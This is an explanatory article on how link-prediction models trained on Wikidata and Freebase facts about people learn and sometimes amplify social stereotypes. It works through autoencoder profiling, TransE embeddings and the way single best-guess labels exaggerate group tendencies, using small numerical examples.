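# How models trained on knowledge-base facts about people reproduce social stereotypes

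## What are knowledge bases, and what does it mean for a model to hold a stereotype?

A knowledge base is a large store of facts in a fixed format that a computer can read. Wikidata, the best-known public example, holds facts about millions of people, such as their citizenship, religion, political party and occupation. Most of these records have gaps, and for more than a decade researchers have trained machine-learning models to guess the missing facts. Such a model learns from the recorded facts which ones tend to occur together, so its guess about a person depends on the groups that person belongs to. Some of the guesses match social stereotypes, for instance that a nurse is a woman or that an army general is a man.

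Knowledge bases are also called knowledge graphs because they can be drawn as a network, with people, places and ideas as points and facts as the lines between them.

### One person's record

The unit of a knowledge base is the triple, a single fact in the order subject, relation, object. Four triples about Angela Merkel, chancellor of Germany from 2005 to 2021, look like this:

- (Angela Merkel, sex or gender, female)
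- (Angela Merkel, country of citizenship, Germany)
- (Angela Merkel, political party, Christian Democratic Union)
- (Angela Merkel, occupation, physicist)

Each kind of fact about a person, such as citizenship or party, is a facet, and a facet can have more than one value. Merkel grew up in East Germany, and the literarybibliography.eu page *Angela Merkel* lists two citizenships for her, Germany and the German Democratic Republic, and four occupations. EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders that takes most of its data from Wikidata, lists Democratic Beginning and the East German Christian Democrats as well as the party she later led. Modellers often discard this detail. *The Profiling Machine* (Ilievski, Hovy and colleagues, 2018), which also uses Merkel as an example, kept one value per facet because its model could not take several.

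Some facets, typically gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality, are sensitive attributes, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is a concern. A knowledge base stores them in the same format as any other facet, so a model can predict Merkel's gender or use it as evidence for other predictions, just as it can with her birthplace.

### Who fills the records, and how much is blank

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Wikipedia, launched Wikidata in 2012 to hold structured facts that all its sites could share. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the gaps in Wikidata, reports more than 100 million concepts and over 560,000 editors. Volunteers do much of the work, and bots copy in material from other databases. Most editors keep to a few subjects that interest them. No formal scheme sets out in advance what a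 record should contain, so some records are very long and many others hold very little.

Freebase was an older knowledge base of the same kind. The American company Metaweb opened it to the public in 2007. Google later bought Metaweb, announced in 2014 that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata, and took it offline in 2016. Researchers kept training models on saved copies of it for years afterwards.

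Merkel's record is unusually full, even for a German politician. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports that gender, occupation and party are nearly complete for 4,325 parliamentary speakers, but that a place of education is recorded for only about 24%. The gaps are much larger for people in general. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found that Wikidata listed a citizenship for 38% of 6.5 million people and an ethnicity for about 1%. A blank means only that nobody has entered the fact. Everyone has a father, but according to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016), Wikidata at that time recorded one for 2% of its people.

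### Guessing the missing facts

Search engines, question-answering systems and recommendation services all draw on knowledge bases, as Ripoll and colleagues describe, and developers also use them to supply language models with facts. None of these systems can get a fact from a knowledge base if nobody has entered it, so researchers work on link prediction, the task of guessing a missing triple from the known ones. Many papers call this knowledge-base completion. A researcher gives the model an incomplete triple such as (Angela Merkel, religion, ?), and the model ranks the possible values from most to least plausible. To test the model, the researcher hides some of the known facts and counts how often the right value ranks near the top, usually among the first ten.

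One modest use is to help Wikidata's editors. Their tool Recoin already shows which facets a record lacks, and *Wiki-based Communities of Interest* (2023) proposes suggesting values as well. For one woman whose record listed no occupation, the method suggested computer scientist, mathematician and engineer, based on the professional community she belonged to. Such a suggestion is only a "calculated guess", and a human editor has to confirm it.

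Ilievski and colleagues wanted a more ambitious model, one that would form expectations about every blank facet of a person at once and revise them with each new fact. People leave out whatever they expect others to assume. A journalist, for example, will normally mention an American's native language only if it isn't English. Software therefore needs expectations of its own to understand such a text. Their example is an army general based in London. Most readers will picture an Englishman until they learn that the general is a Dame Commander of the Order of the British Empire, a title for women. Ilievski and colleagues also thought the model could help catch mistakes, since a value far from the expected one may be an error.

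They distinguish their task, finding the typical value for a group, from link prediction, which looks for the correct value for an individual. In practice the difference is small. A model with no information on a person's religion has to infer it mostly from the religions of people with similar records, so its prediction will tend to be the typical value.

Most link prediction models use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a person, a value or a relation. Training adjusts these numbers until the model rates the facts in the knowledge base as plausible. People with similar records end up with similar embeddings, so what the model learns about some of them carries over to the others. A model trained only on triples has no access to what English speakers associate with the words "female" and "nurse". It treats them as arbitrary identifiers, so any association between them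 has to come from the pattern of the facts and how the model generalises from it.

### What counts as a stereotype

The journalist Walter Lippmann introduced the word "stereotype" to the study of society in his 1922 book *Public Opinion*. Social psychologists have not agreed on a definition since. Schneider (2004) quotes fourteen definitions in *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, and several of the older ones make error part of the meaning. Katz and Braly (1935) described a stereotype as a fixed impression with very little basis in the facts, and Gordon Allport (1954) called it an exaggerated belief.

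In 1981, Richard Ashmore and Frances Del Boca offered a more neutral definition of a stereotype as a set of beliefs about the attributes of a group's members. Ilievski and colleagues apply this definition to the expectations that their models produce. *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) also adopts it, because it does not assume that stereotypes are inaccurate, bad or related to prejudice, but allows that they may be any of these. Schneider also argues against making inaccuracy part of the definition, because accurate and inaccurate generalisations about people may well arise in the same way, and a definition that covered only the inaccurate ones would divide the subject before anyone had looked at the evidence.

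If a stereotype need not be false or unfair, it is hard to see how it differs from any other generalisation about people, even though the word is ordinarily used as a criticism. Schneider largely accepts this point. He thinks the difference lies less in how the mind works than in the fact that people can object to what is said about them. A lawyer can protest at the idea that lawyers are greedy, for example, whereas a bear cannot object to a generalisation about bears.

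The neutral definition is practical for studying models because a researcher can establish from output alone that a model tends to predict that nurses are women. Finding out whether that prediction is true or harmful takes other evidence. A model "holds" a stereotype if it gives some value a higher or lower probability because a person belongs to a group, which doesn't require the model to have an opinion or ill will. "Bias" usually has a stronger meaning. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of research on social bias in knowledge graphs, uses the word for a systematic and unfair difference in how a model or data set represents some groups compared with others. Under these definitions, a model can hold a stereotype without being biased, although people often disagree about whether a given case fits that description.

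### True of the data, true of the world, fair to the person

People can easily confuse three questions about such an expectation: whether it is true of the group in the data, whether it is true of the group in the world, and whether it is fair to apply it to one person.

We can check whether a stereotype is true of the group in the data by counting. In Kronk's audit, women made up 81% of the nurses in Wikidata and 11% of the physicists. A model that predicts that a nurse in Wikidata is a woman has therefore learned a pattern that is in the records. Among opera singers the split is almost exactly even, so if a model trained on these records strongly predicted that an opera singer was a woman, we would have to look for the cause in the model.

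But the records may be a poor sample of the world. Kraft and Usbeck cite a finding that "researcher" is the most frequent occupation in Wikidata, whereas only about 2% of people in the United States do research for a living. A model that answered "researcher" for every stranger would agree with the data but be wrong about nearly everyone in the United States. Checking an expectation against the world requires a source outside the knowledge base. Jussim and colleagues describe a procedure for human beliefs that also applies to models: measure the belief, find a suitable criterion such as a census, and compare the two. They insist on all three steps. A real difference between two groups doesn't show that people's beliefs about it are accurate, since people may believe it is much larger or smaller than it is. Psychologists have long disputed how well human stereotypes do on such tests.

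An expectation that is true of both the data and the world can still be wrong to apply to a particular person, partly because it may be false of that person. Jussim and colleagues distinguish accuracy about a group from accuracy about an individual, and Schneider points out that even a sound generalisation leads to mistakes about individuals. Some of these mistakes hardly matter, such as expecting a red apple to be sweet when it is sour. But when an employer rejects a hard-working black man in the belief that black men are lazy, the mistake harms the applicant.

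The other part of the problem is moral, and better statistics would not solve it. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of US presidents, all of whom have been men so far. A knowledge base that contains only male presidents is correct, but a model that inferred from it that women cannot or will not become president would be wrong about American law and would treat women's past exclusion as a reason to expect more of it. Kraft and Usbeck would rather have models reason from the world as it should be than from the world as it is, a moral position that data about past presidents cannot confirm or refute.

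Many people object to using some group statistics even when the numbers are right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues called these statistics "forbidden base rates" (a base rate is how common something is in a group). Someone calculating probabilities correctly would use them, but a community committed to equality may condemn anyone who does. Jussim and colleagues list this pressure among the likely reasons psychologists went decades without testing whether stereotypes are accurate.

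### What is common in a group and what sets it apart

"Florida residents are elderly" is a well-known American stereotype, and whether it is true depends on how one reads it. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the 2010 census only about 17% of Floridians were 65 or over, and the largest age bracket was 19 to 44, much as in the country as a whole. But old people are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, so old age distinguishes Floridians from other Americans even though most Floridians are not old. Red hair similarly distinguishes the Irish, although only about 10% of them have it.

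Bordalo and colleagues, who are economists, argue that many human stereotypes form in this way. On their account, people first think of the attribute whose share in the group is largest relative to its share in some comparison group, and then overestimate how many members have it. A stereotype should therefore change with the comparison group. They tested this in the laboratory with collections of everyday objects. When they kept one collection the same and replaced the one beside it, participants' estimates for the unchanged collection shifted towards whatever now set it apart. Some psychologists had already made distinctiveness part of the definition of a stereotype. Schneider quotes, for example, a 1980 definition by McCauley and colleagues that restricts stereotypes to generalisations that "distinguish that class from others".

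The two readings can also lead to different conclusions about a knowledge base. By Kronk's figures, women are 98% of the beauty pageant contestants in Wikidata but only 29% of the people with a stated gender. A woman in Wikidata is therefore about 120 times as likely as a man to have that occupation on her record. Contestants may still be a tiny fraction of all the women there, and a model that had learned the data well would then hardly ever rank the occupation first for a woman. The association would show up only in a comparison between the model's probability for a woman, which is low, and its probability for a man, which is far lower.

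## How does a model learn what to expect of a person from a table of facts?

Take a made-up table of 100 people with only two facets, native language and political party:

| | Party A | Party B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of X | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Speakers of Y | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Everyone | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A model that has learned this table well gives a new speaker of X a 75% chance of belonging to party A. If the person's language isn't given, the model gives 55%, the base rate. The 20-point increase comes from the person speaking X, so it is a stereotype in the neutral sense, and in this case an accurate one.

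Now suppose the model has to name one party per person. If it uses language alone, its most accurate choice for every speaker of X is A, which is wrong for 15 of the 60. Someone who saw only these answers would think that all speakers of X support A, even though the model learned that 75% do.

### Groups and profiles

The "profiling machine" that Ilievski and colleagues built in 2018 does the same thing with a much larger table. They start from a fixed list of n facets, x₁ to xₙ, each with the set of values that occur in the knowledge base. A group is any set of k facets with known values:

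g = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)}

So {(religion, Buddhism)} is the group of all Buddhists, and {(religion, Buddhism), (citizenship, USA)} is the group of American Buddhists. The profile of a group keeps these known values and adds a probability distribution d for each of the other n − k facets:

pr(g) = g ∪ {(xₖ₊₁, dₖ₊₁), …, (xₙ, dₙ)}

In the party table, the profile of {(language, X)} adds one distribution, 75% A and 25% B. If we know nothing about a person, they belong to the group with no known values, whose profile consists of the base rates. Each new fact narrows the group, and the model recomputes all the remaining distributions. Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a man whose native language is Inuktitut. They presume that most people would take him for a Canadian, a Catholic and a Conservative voter, but would change their minds about the party if they learned that he was born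 in the 19th century.

The party table also shows how profiling differs from link prediction. If a speaker of X belongs to party B, the profile "75% A, 25% B" still correctly describes speakers of X as a group, but "A" is the wrong answer to a link prediction query about that person.

We can read the profiles off the table by counting when there are two facets, but not when there are 14, as in the data that Ilievski and colleagues used. They calculate that the 14 facets allow about 10³⁹ combinations of values, for 3.2 million people. Most groups defined by several facets have no members in the data, and many others have one or two. A model therefore has to estimate what to expect of a group with no members in the data from similar groups.

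### How the autoencoder works

The main model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. Training it would be pointless if it could simply copy the input, so the design makes copying difficult.

The input is one person's record. Each possible value of a facet, such as "German" or "Christian Democratic Union", has its own embedding of 30 numbers, initially random. The software looks up the embedding of each known value and joins them end to end, which makes 14 × 30 = 420 numbers. It masks the blanks, so a missing religion does not count as evidence.

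These 420 numbers feed into a single hidden layer of 128 units, each of which computes a weighted combination of all of them. The layer is much narrower than the input, so it compresses them. It can't store each person separately, so it has to pick up regularities that hold for many people.

The network uses the hidden layer to compute its output, a probability for every possible value of every facet. Ilievski and colleagues kept at most 3,000 values per facet, which left about 22,000 values in total for their largest data set. Based on these sizes, the network has roughly 3.5 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by present standards.

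Most of the learning depends on dropout. Each time a record is used in training, the software deletes each known value with a probability of 0.5 but still requires the network to predict it. In the party table, a speaker of X who belongs to A would appear with both facts, only the language, only the party or neither, each a quarter of the time. When only the language is left, the network has to predict the party from it, and when neither fact is left, it can do no better than predict the base rates. Dropout thus trains the network to predict from however many facts are available, which it needs to do for records that are mostly blank.

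Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, and Ilievski and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ [x log z + (1 − x) log(1 − z)]

Here z is the probability the network gave to a value, and x is 1 if that value is the recorded one and 0 otherwise. After each batch of 64 people, the software adjusts the weights and embeddings slightly to reduce the loss.

If the network gives speakers of X a probability q of belonging to party A, its average loss on them is −(0.75 log q + 0.25 log(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = 0.75. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.56. It rises to 0.69 if the network is undecided at q = 0.5, and to 1.16 if it is nearly certain at q = 0.99, because it then gives the correct answer for the 15 members of party B a probability of only 0.01. Training therefore favors learning the tendency at its actual strength in the records, without anyone specifying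 that language matters to politics. The 45 records that pair X with A push q up, the 15 that pair X with B push it down, and it settles at 0.75, where the two balance.

Similar values tend to get similar embeddings, so the network's guesses about speakers of a rare language draw on what it has learned about a more common language that occurs with the same citizenships and birthplaces. This helps when the two groups are alike, but otherwise the network makes predictions about the rarer group that the group's own records do not support.

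Some facets were sparse, so if nobody in a batch had a value for one, the software added a randomly chosen person who did. Ilievski and colleagues say that sparse facets were still a problem. They also converted dates, which did not fit the format, into a century of birth and a range for the length of life.

### A second model and two simple rivals

The second model's input is not the person's record but an embedding of the person, a list of 1,000 numbers that somebody else had already trained. Its hidden layer of 128 units, its output and its loss are the same as the autoencoder's. For Angela Merkel, the autoencoder receives "German" and "Christian Democratic Union", and the second model receives her embedding.

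Those embeddings represent Freebase entities but were trained on a news corpus, according to *The role of knowledge in determining identity of long-tail entities* (Ilievski, Hovy and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal version of the work. The 2018 paper describes them as trained on Freebase, which would mean that both models learned from knowledge-base facts. The embeddings were made with Google's *word2vec*, a tool that learns a list of numbers for each word by using it to predict the words around it. Google trained them on 100 billion words of news articles and released more than 1.4 million of them, for people and things, using Freebase's names only as labels.

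The second model does something different from profiling, because its input represents one individual and reflects what journalists wrote about that person, possibly including the fact the model has to guess. For example, news stories about Merkel call her "she" and name her party. Ilievski and colleagues masked the answer in the autoencoder's input, but they could not do so for this model because nobody knows which of the 1,000 numbers encode which fact.

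Both models were compared with two simple methods. The first always predicts the most frequent value. If more politicians in the data are American than any other nationality, it predicts that every politician is American. It ignores the person's other facets, so any method that has learned something from them should beat it.

The second is a naive Bayes classifier, which uses the other facets but treats each as a separate piece of evidence. For a speaker of X, it multiplies the base rate of party A by the share of A's members who speak X, 0.55 × 45/55 = 0.45. The same calculation for party B gives 0.45 × 15/45 = 0.15. Scaled to add up to one, these give the correct 75% and 25%. But the classifier can go wrong when facets overlap. Suppose the table also recorded region of birth, and that all speakers of X and nobody else came from the north. Region would add no information, but the classifier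 would count the same evidence twice and raise its estimate for party A to 88%. Its probabilities would therefore exaggerate the tendency even before it had to choose a single answer. A network with a hidden layer can learn that the two facets carry the same information.

### The data and the scores

Ilievski and colleagues took their 3.2 million people from Wikidata and made two smaller sets, one of politicians and one of actors. They used 80% of each set for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 10% for testing. In the largest training set, 2.4 million people had a gender listed and 1.5 million a citizenship, but only 32,311 had a religion, about one person in eighty. Occupation was used only to select the politicians and actors and was not among the 14 facets in the test, so the test can't show whether the model predicts that nurses are women.

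For each test person they hid a known value, let the model predict it, and counted a success if the value with the highest probability was the recorded one. This measure is called top-1 accuracy. The second model needs a ready-made embedding, which many people in Wikidata don't have, so the published scores come from smaller samples of people who do. Here are some of the scores for people in general, in per cent:

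| Facet | Most frequent value | Naive Bayes | Autoencoder | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 29.1 | 57.4 | 66.5 | 78.5 |
| Religion | 27.5 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 71.4 |
| Political party | 13.2 | 29.7 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Gender | 82.6 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| Native language | 44.7 | 69.4 | 87.6 | 33.3 |
| Place of birth | 2.9 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

The autoencoder named the right citizenship more than twice as often as always guessing the most frequent value would, and the right party three times as often. It also beat naive Bayes by 9 percentage points on citizenship and 12 on party. Ilievski and colleagues conclude that it had picked up dependencies among several facets that naive Bayes can't represent. But naive Bayes did better on politicians' birthplaces, where it was right 55% of the time and the autoencoder only 24%.

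A model can score well without having learned a stereotype. In 2020, Ilievski and colleagues examined the predictions for Brad Wenstrup, a Republican from Cincinnati, Ohio, who had served in the US House of Representatives. Both models correctly gave his citizenship, office, place of work and century of birth. But members of the House must be American citizens, so his citizenship follows from his office. Most parties also belong to one country, and much of the gain on party and citizenship may come from such links rather than from stereotypes.

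We would most expect a stereotype in gender, but the autoencoder predicted gender slightly less accurately than always answering "male" would. The same was true for politicians, with 83.2% accuracy against 85.2%. For actors, where the sexes are about equally common, the autoencoder beat always guessing the most frequent value, by 55.2% to 49.7%, but naive Bayes reached 58.0%. Gender could still be strongly associated with the other 13 facets, because top-1 accuracy can miss such an association. For example, if an award raised the probability that its winner is a woman from 17% to 45%, the association would be strong, but the top guess would still be "male" and the score would not change. To detect it, we would have to compare the probabilities themselves.

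The second model scores far higher on gender, at 95.8%, but its embeddings come from news text, so the gain is not evidence about what a model can learn from knowledge-base facts alone. The test was also probably small. Ilievski and colleagues do not report how many people they tested on each facet, but the score on religion, 71.43%, matches five right answers out of seven. The scores on native language and cause of death, 33.33% and 15.38%, match one out of three and two out of thirteen. All 14 of the second model's scores for people in general equal fractions with a denominator of 104 or less, which would be very unlikely if the test had been large.

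If the religion score rests on seven people, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30% and 96%, so we can't say that the second model beat the autoencoder. The citizenship score is more reliable. It is consistent with 73 correct answers out of 93, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and the autoencoder's 66.5% falls just outside that range. Some of the scores for actors are even less informative than the religion score. On political party, three methods got exactly 50% and the second model got 0%; on position held, the same three got 50% and the second model got 100%. Only 232 actors in the full training set had a party listed. These figures probably come from a handful of people, so I would not draw conclusions from them.

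The people with ready-made embeddings are also an unusual sample, since each was prominent enough in the news to receive one. Ilievski and colleagues report that the autoencoder and the two simple methods scored similarly on the full data, but even that test covers only people whose value somebody had entered. The model's accuracy in guessing religion is unknown for the other 79 in 80 people, whose religion would actually need to be guessed.

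### Why another fact can make a guess worse

Accuracy also depends on how varied the values of a facet are. Ilievski and colleagues measure this by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each value. Entropy is zero if everyone has the same value and highest if all values are equally common. In the largest data set, gender has an entropy of 0.64 bits, because most people in it are men, and place of education has 9.28 bits. To compare facets with different numbers of values, they also give a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. Their formula divides H by the logarithm of the number of people with a value, which would give 0.51 for education, but they report 0.80, the result of dividing by the logarithm of the number of values, 3,000. The reported figure fits their explanation that 1 means an even spread, so the error is probably in the formula and does not affect the accuracy scores.

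In general, the simple methods are hard to beat where entropy is low, and the other facets help more where it is high. But knowing more of those facets does not always improve the guess. When Ilievski and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's accuracy for politicians against the number of known facets, accuracy rose for citizenship, stayed flat for gender, and fell slightly for place of birth. They attribute the flat result for gender to the predominance of men.

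Their explanation is that as the description of a person becomes more specific, predictions get worse for a facet with thousands of possible values and improve for one with fewer. Wenstrup's case suggests how this works. His party, office and university all point to one country, so each additional fact makes his citizenship more certain, but the same facts narrow down his birthplace only roughly. The autoencoder's top three guesses for his birthplace were all in Michigan, which borders Ohio.

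A more specific group also has fewer members to learn from. Suppose the party table had a third facet, home town, that was unrelated to politics, and included three speakers of X from one small town. In about one in six such towns, at least two of the three would belong to party B by chance. A model that learned this pattern would predict B for the next speaker of X from that town and have a 75% chance of being wrong, compared with 25% if it predicted from language alone.

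With unlimited data, an ideal model would never lose accuracy on average by learning another fact, since it could always ignore that fact, but a real model has limited data and can't reliably identify which facts to ignore. Some of the trend may also come from differences between politicians with full records and those with sparse ones.

Ilievski and colleagues also borrow a distinction that the psychologists Stone, Gage and Leavitt drew in 1957 between accurate and inaccurate shifts in people's guesses about one another. Learning that a person speaks Y moves the model's guess about their party towards the truth for the 30 speakers in party B but away from it for the 10 in party A, even though the model uses the fact correctly in both cases.

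### What a single best guess does to a tendency

A profile is a set of probabilities, and a well-trained network can get those about right, so none of this forces a model to exaggerate. The exaggeration in the opening example appears when someone keeps only the most probable guess.

One alternative is to draw each answer at random according to the probabilities, naming party A for three in four speakers of X. The answers then have the right proportions, but only 62.5% of them are correct (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), instead of 75%. The model can't tell the 15 members of party B from the 45 members of A, so it can't get both the proportions and the individuals right.

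Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a similar example in which two thirds of the female health workers pictured are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible will call every one of them a nurse. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even when two classes are nearly equal in size, the best possible classifier can predict one of them almost always if the evidence separates them poorly.

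Taori and Hashimoto studied what happens when such answers become training data. Suppose the party table gains 60 more speakers of X with no recorded party, and software fills in the top guess, A, for all of them. The table now lists 105 of its 120 speakers of X as members of A, and a model trained on it will learn a tendency of 87.5%. After another such round, it will learn 92%. They proved that fresh human data limits this drift. If people add as many new records as the model does, the bias of its answers cannot exceed twice a bound on the error that one round of training introduces. They also found that models whose answers resemble random draws from the data are more stable than models that always choose the most likely answer.

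*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a widely used commercial file on American voters. Many states do not record voters' race, so data companies estimate it from facts such as name and address. The file contains both the estimated probabilities and a single label, which is essentially the most likely group. In North Carolina, where voters can state their own race when they register, 28.2% fewer voters were labeled Black than had described themselves as Black, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this, and replacing the probabilities with single labels accounted for the other 11.9. The probabilities alone would have overcounted Asian voters by 10.8%, but the labels undercounted them by 20.1%.

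Dong and colleagues also prove that better probabilities are not enough to solve the problem, because even an ideal model's top guesses can overcount the majority as long as some uncertainty remains. They recommend using the probabilities directly where possible. When each person needs a label, they choose all the labels together so that the totals match the probabilities, and give the less likely label to people for whom the decision was close. This barely reduced accuracy in their data. It would work less well in the party table, where the model can't tell speakers of X apart and so there are no close cases.

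Another option is to leave the blank empty when the model is unsure. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) do this for spreadsheets in *Auto-Fill*. They argue that ordinary language models are unsuited to filling gaps because they are overconfident and always produce an answer. Their system combines three small language models, specialised in knowledge, reasoning and writing code, and makes a suggestion only when it is confident enough to meet the precision the user sets. At a required precision of 80%, a well-calibrated system would not guess the party of anyone in our table.

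Filling in a value only when its probability is high seems sensible for spreadsheets in general, but it causes problems with facts about groups of people. Dong and colleagues found that labelling only voters whose most likely group had a probability of at least 80% made the skew worse and left many people without a label. Members of small minorities seldom reach such a threshold, so they are the most likely to go unlabelled.

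Some current tools keep the whole distribution. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) describes TabPFN, a neural network for tables that learns in advance to approximate the probabilities a correct statistical calculation would give. TabPFN's makers also offer a version that fills in missing values column by column, which is close to the 2018 scheme but uses a far more capable network.

Language models can also exaggerate a tendency when researchers describe a person to them and ask how that person would answer a survey. One measure of this is the share of the variation in answers that a person's group explains. In the party table, language explains about 24% of the variation in party, but it explains all of the variation in a model's answers when the model gives only its top guess. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) applies a similar measure to the General Social Survey, a long-running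 American study. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the answers models gave for them. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models.

These models learned mainly from text, so they may exaggerate for reasons other than a best-guess rule. How they receive the facts seems to matter. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), five of seven language models exaggerated the differences between groups when given a profile of the person, similar to what a knowledge base holds. Only two did so when the information came in a dialogue, although the answers of all seven still varied less within each group than those of real people.

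## How do graph embeddings let gender or religion shape a guess about occupation?

The autoencoder bases its guess on the facts it receives about a person and has no stored entry for any individual. The other main family of link prediction models, usually called graph embeddings, learns one embedding for every person, value and relation in the knowledge base. To guess Angela Merkel's occupation, such a model looks up the embeddings of Merkel, the relation "occupation" and each candidate answer. A score function then gives each triple of person, relation and answer a number, with higher numbers for more plausible triples.

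An embedding is also called a vector because its numbers can serve as coordinates that place the person or value at a point in space.

### The TransE score

The best-known model of this kind is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in 2013 in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. The idea is that adding the relation's vector to the person's vector should lead to the vector of the right answer. Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, write the score as

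s = (person + relation) · object

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the first numbers of the two vectors together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adds up the results. The score is high when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

A common variant uses the squared distance between person + relation and the object, with a smaller distance counting as more plausible. The two are closely related:

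‖person + relation − object‖² = ‖person + relation‖² + ‖object‖² − 2 (person + relation) · object

For a given person and relation, the first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second term is also the same if all the candidates' vectors have the same length, which Bordes and colleagues enforce. The nearest candidate then also has the highest dot product, so the two versions rank a person's possible occupations identically if they use the same vectors. Training with one version or the other may produce different vectors, however.

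These models can be very small. To model a part of Freebase with 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, Bordes and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers each, about 0.8 million numbers in all. The model ranked the right answer in its top ten 47% of the time.

### How training moves the vectors

The vectors start out random. A knowledge base contains only facts that somebody believed to be true, so the software makes false examples by replacing the subject or object of a true triple with a random entity. It might turn (Angela Merkel, occupation, physicist) into (Angela Merkel, occupation, Hamburg) or (Brazil, occupation, physicist). It then adjusts the vectors to raise the score of the true triple and lower the scores of the altered ones.

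Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, used 1,000 altered triples for each true one. They convert the 1,001 scores into probabilities that add up to one, with p = exp(s) / Σ exp(s), and the loss is −log p for the true triple. Suppose the software has altered only the object, and write q for person + relation. The simplest training method then changes the object vectors as follows, where η is a small step size:

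- true object: + η (1 − p) q
- each altered object: − η p q, with that object's own p

Training therefore moves the true object's vector towards q and the altered objects' vectors away from q, with the largest steps where the model is most wrong. It also moves the person's vector towards the true object's vector and away from those of the altered objects.

Bordes and colleagues made one altered triple at a time and adjusted the vectors only if the true triple did not score better than the altered one by a set margin. They also kept resetting the entity vectors to length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the loss just by making them longer.

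### One vector for every relation

Models are designed to use the same vector for a person whichever relation they are scoring. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) explains that shared vectors let information pass from one triple to another, so a birthplace can help to predict a citizenship. But this sharing can also carry connections that people find unacceptable. Training on (person, gender, male) moves the person's vector towards "male" and away from "female". As Fisher and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper, that is uncontroversial in itself, but the same vector then helps to score (person, profession, banker).

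In the dot-product version of TransE the connection is especially direct, because the score splits into two parts:

s = person · object + relation · object

The second part is the same for everybody. It raises or lowers each occupation's score, much like a base rate. If we compare two people's scores for "banker", it cancels out and leaves (person₁ − person₂) · banker. If the two differ along the line from "female" to "male", and the vector for "banker" leans towards "male", the man gets the higher score, and the relation "occupation" cannot remove this effect of gender.

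The vector for "banker" leans towards men because most of the bankers in the data are men. Fisher and colleagues counted 6,664 men and 280 women among the bankers in Wikidata in 2019. Each true triple about a banker moves the "banker" vector towards that person's vector, and 24 times out of 25 that person is a man. There were 1,896 women and 212 men among the nurses, so "nurse" moves towards a woman's vector nine times out of ten.

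The altered triples also matter because they push each occupation away from randomly chosen people, and most people in Wikidata are men (about 78% of those with a recorded gender in the 2020 data). An occupation should therefore lean towards "male" only if men are more common in it than in Wikidata as a whole. By the 2019 counts, 77% of translators were men, so "translator" should hardly lean either way. "Visual artist" should lean towards "female", even though 62% of visual artists were men. The same kind of comparison with a wider population makes old age the stereotype of Floridians. This argument is simplified, because everything else on these people's records also moves the vectors.

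The 2019 experiments used 200 numbers per vector, which leaves room to store gender in places where the occupation vectors are zero. Training fills those places because gender improves the guesses. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, built a data set from Wikidata in which a model has to predict whether someone is a politician. Among the people whose gender and occupation are both recorded, 77% of the men are politicians but only 21% of the women. A model that always answered "politician" would be right 67% of the time, and one that answered "politician" only for men would be right 77% of the time. Using gender can therefore raise accuracy by ten percentage points, so training for accuracy alone favors using it.

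Religion, like gender, can often be predicted from a person's vector. Fisher and colleagues trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a sensitive attribute from a person's vector, on ordinary TransE vectors from Wikidata. It was right about gender for 99.8% of people and religion for 84.3%, compared with 77.7% and 38.1% for always guessing the most common value.

### An example in two dimensions

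Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and training has produced these:

- male (1, 0) and female (−1, 0)
- banker (0.8, 0.6) and nurse (−0.8, 0.6)

The first number represents gender, and the second is something that bankers and nurses have in common. Let the vector for the relation "occupation" be (0, 1), and take a man at (0.2, 0) and a woman at (−0.2, 0). Adding the relation puts them at (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, 1), and the scores are:

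| | Banker | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Man, at (0.2, 1) | 0.2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.76 | 0.2 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.44 |
| Woman, at (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.44 | −0.2 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.76 |

The model ranks "banker" first for the man and "nurse" first for the woman, although their vectors differ only in the number that predicts gender. If that number were zero, a person would score 0.6 for both occupations. If these were the only two possible occupations, the man's scores would translate into just a 58% chance of being a banker.

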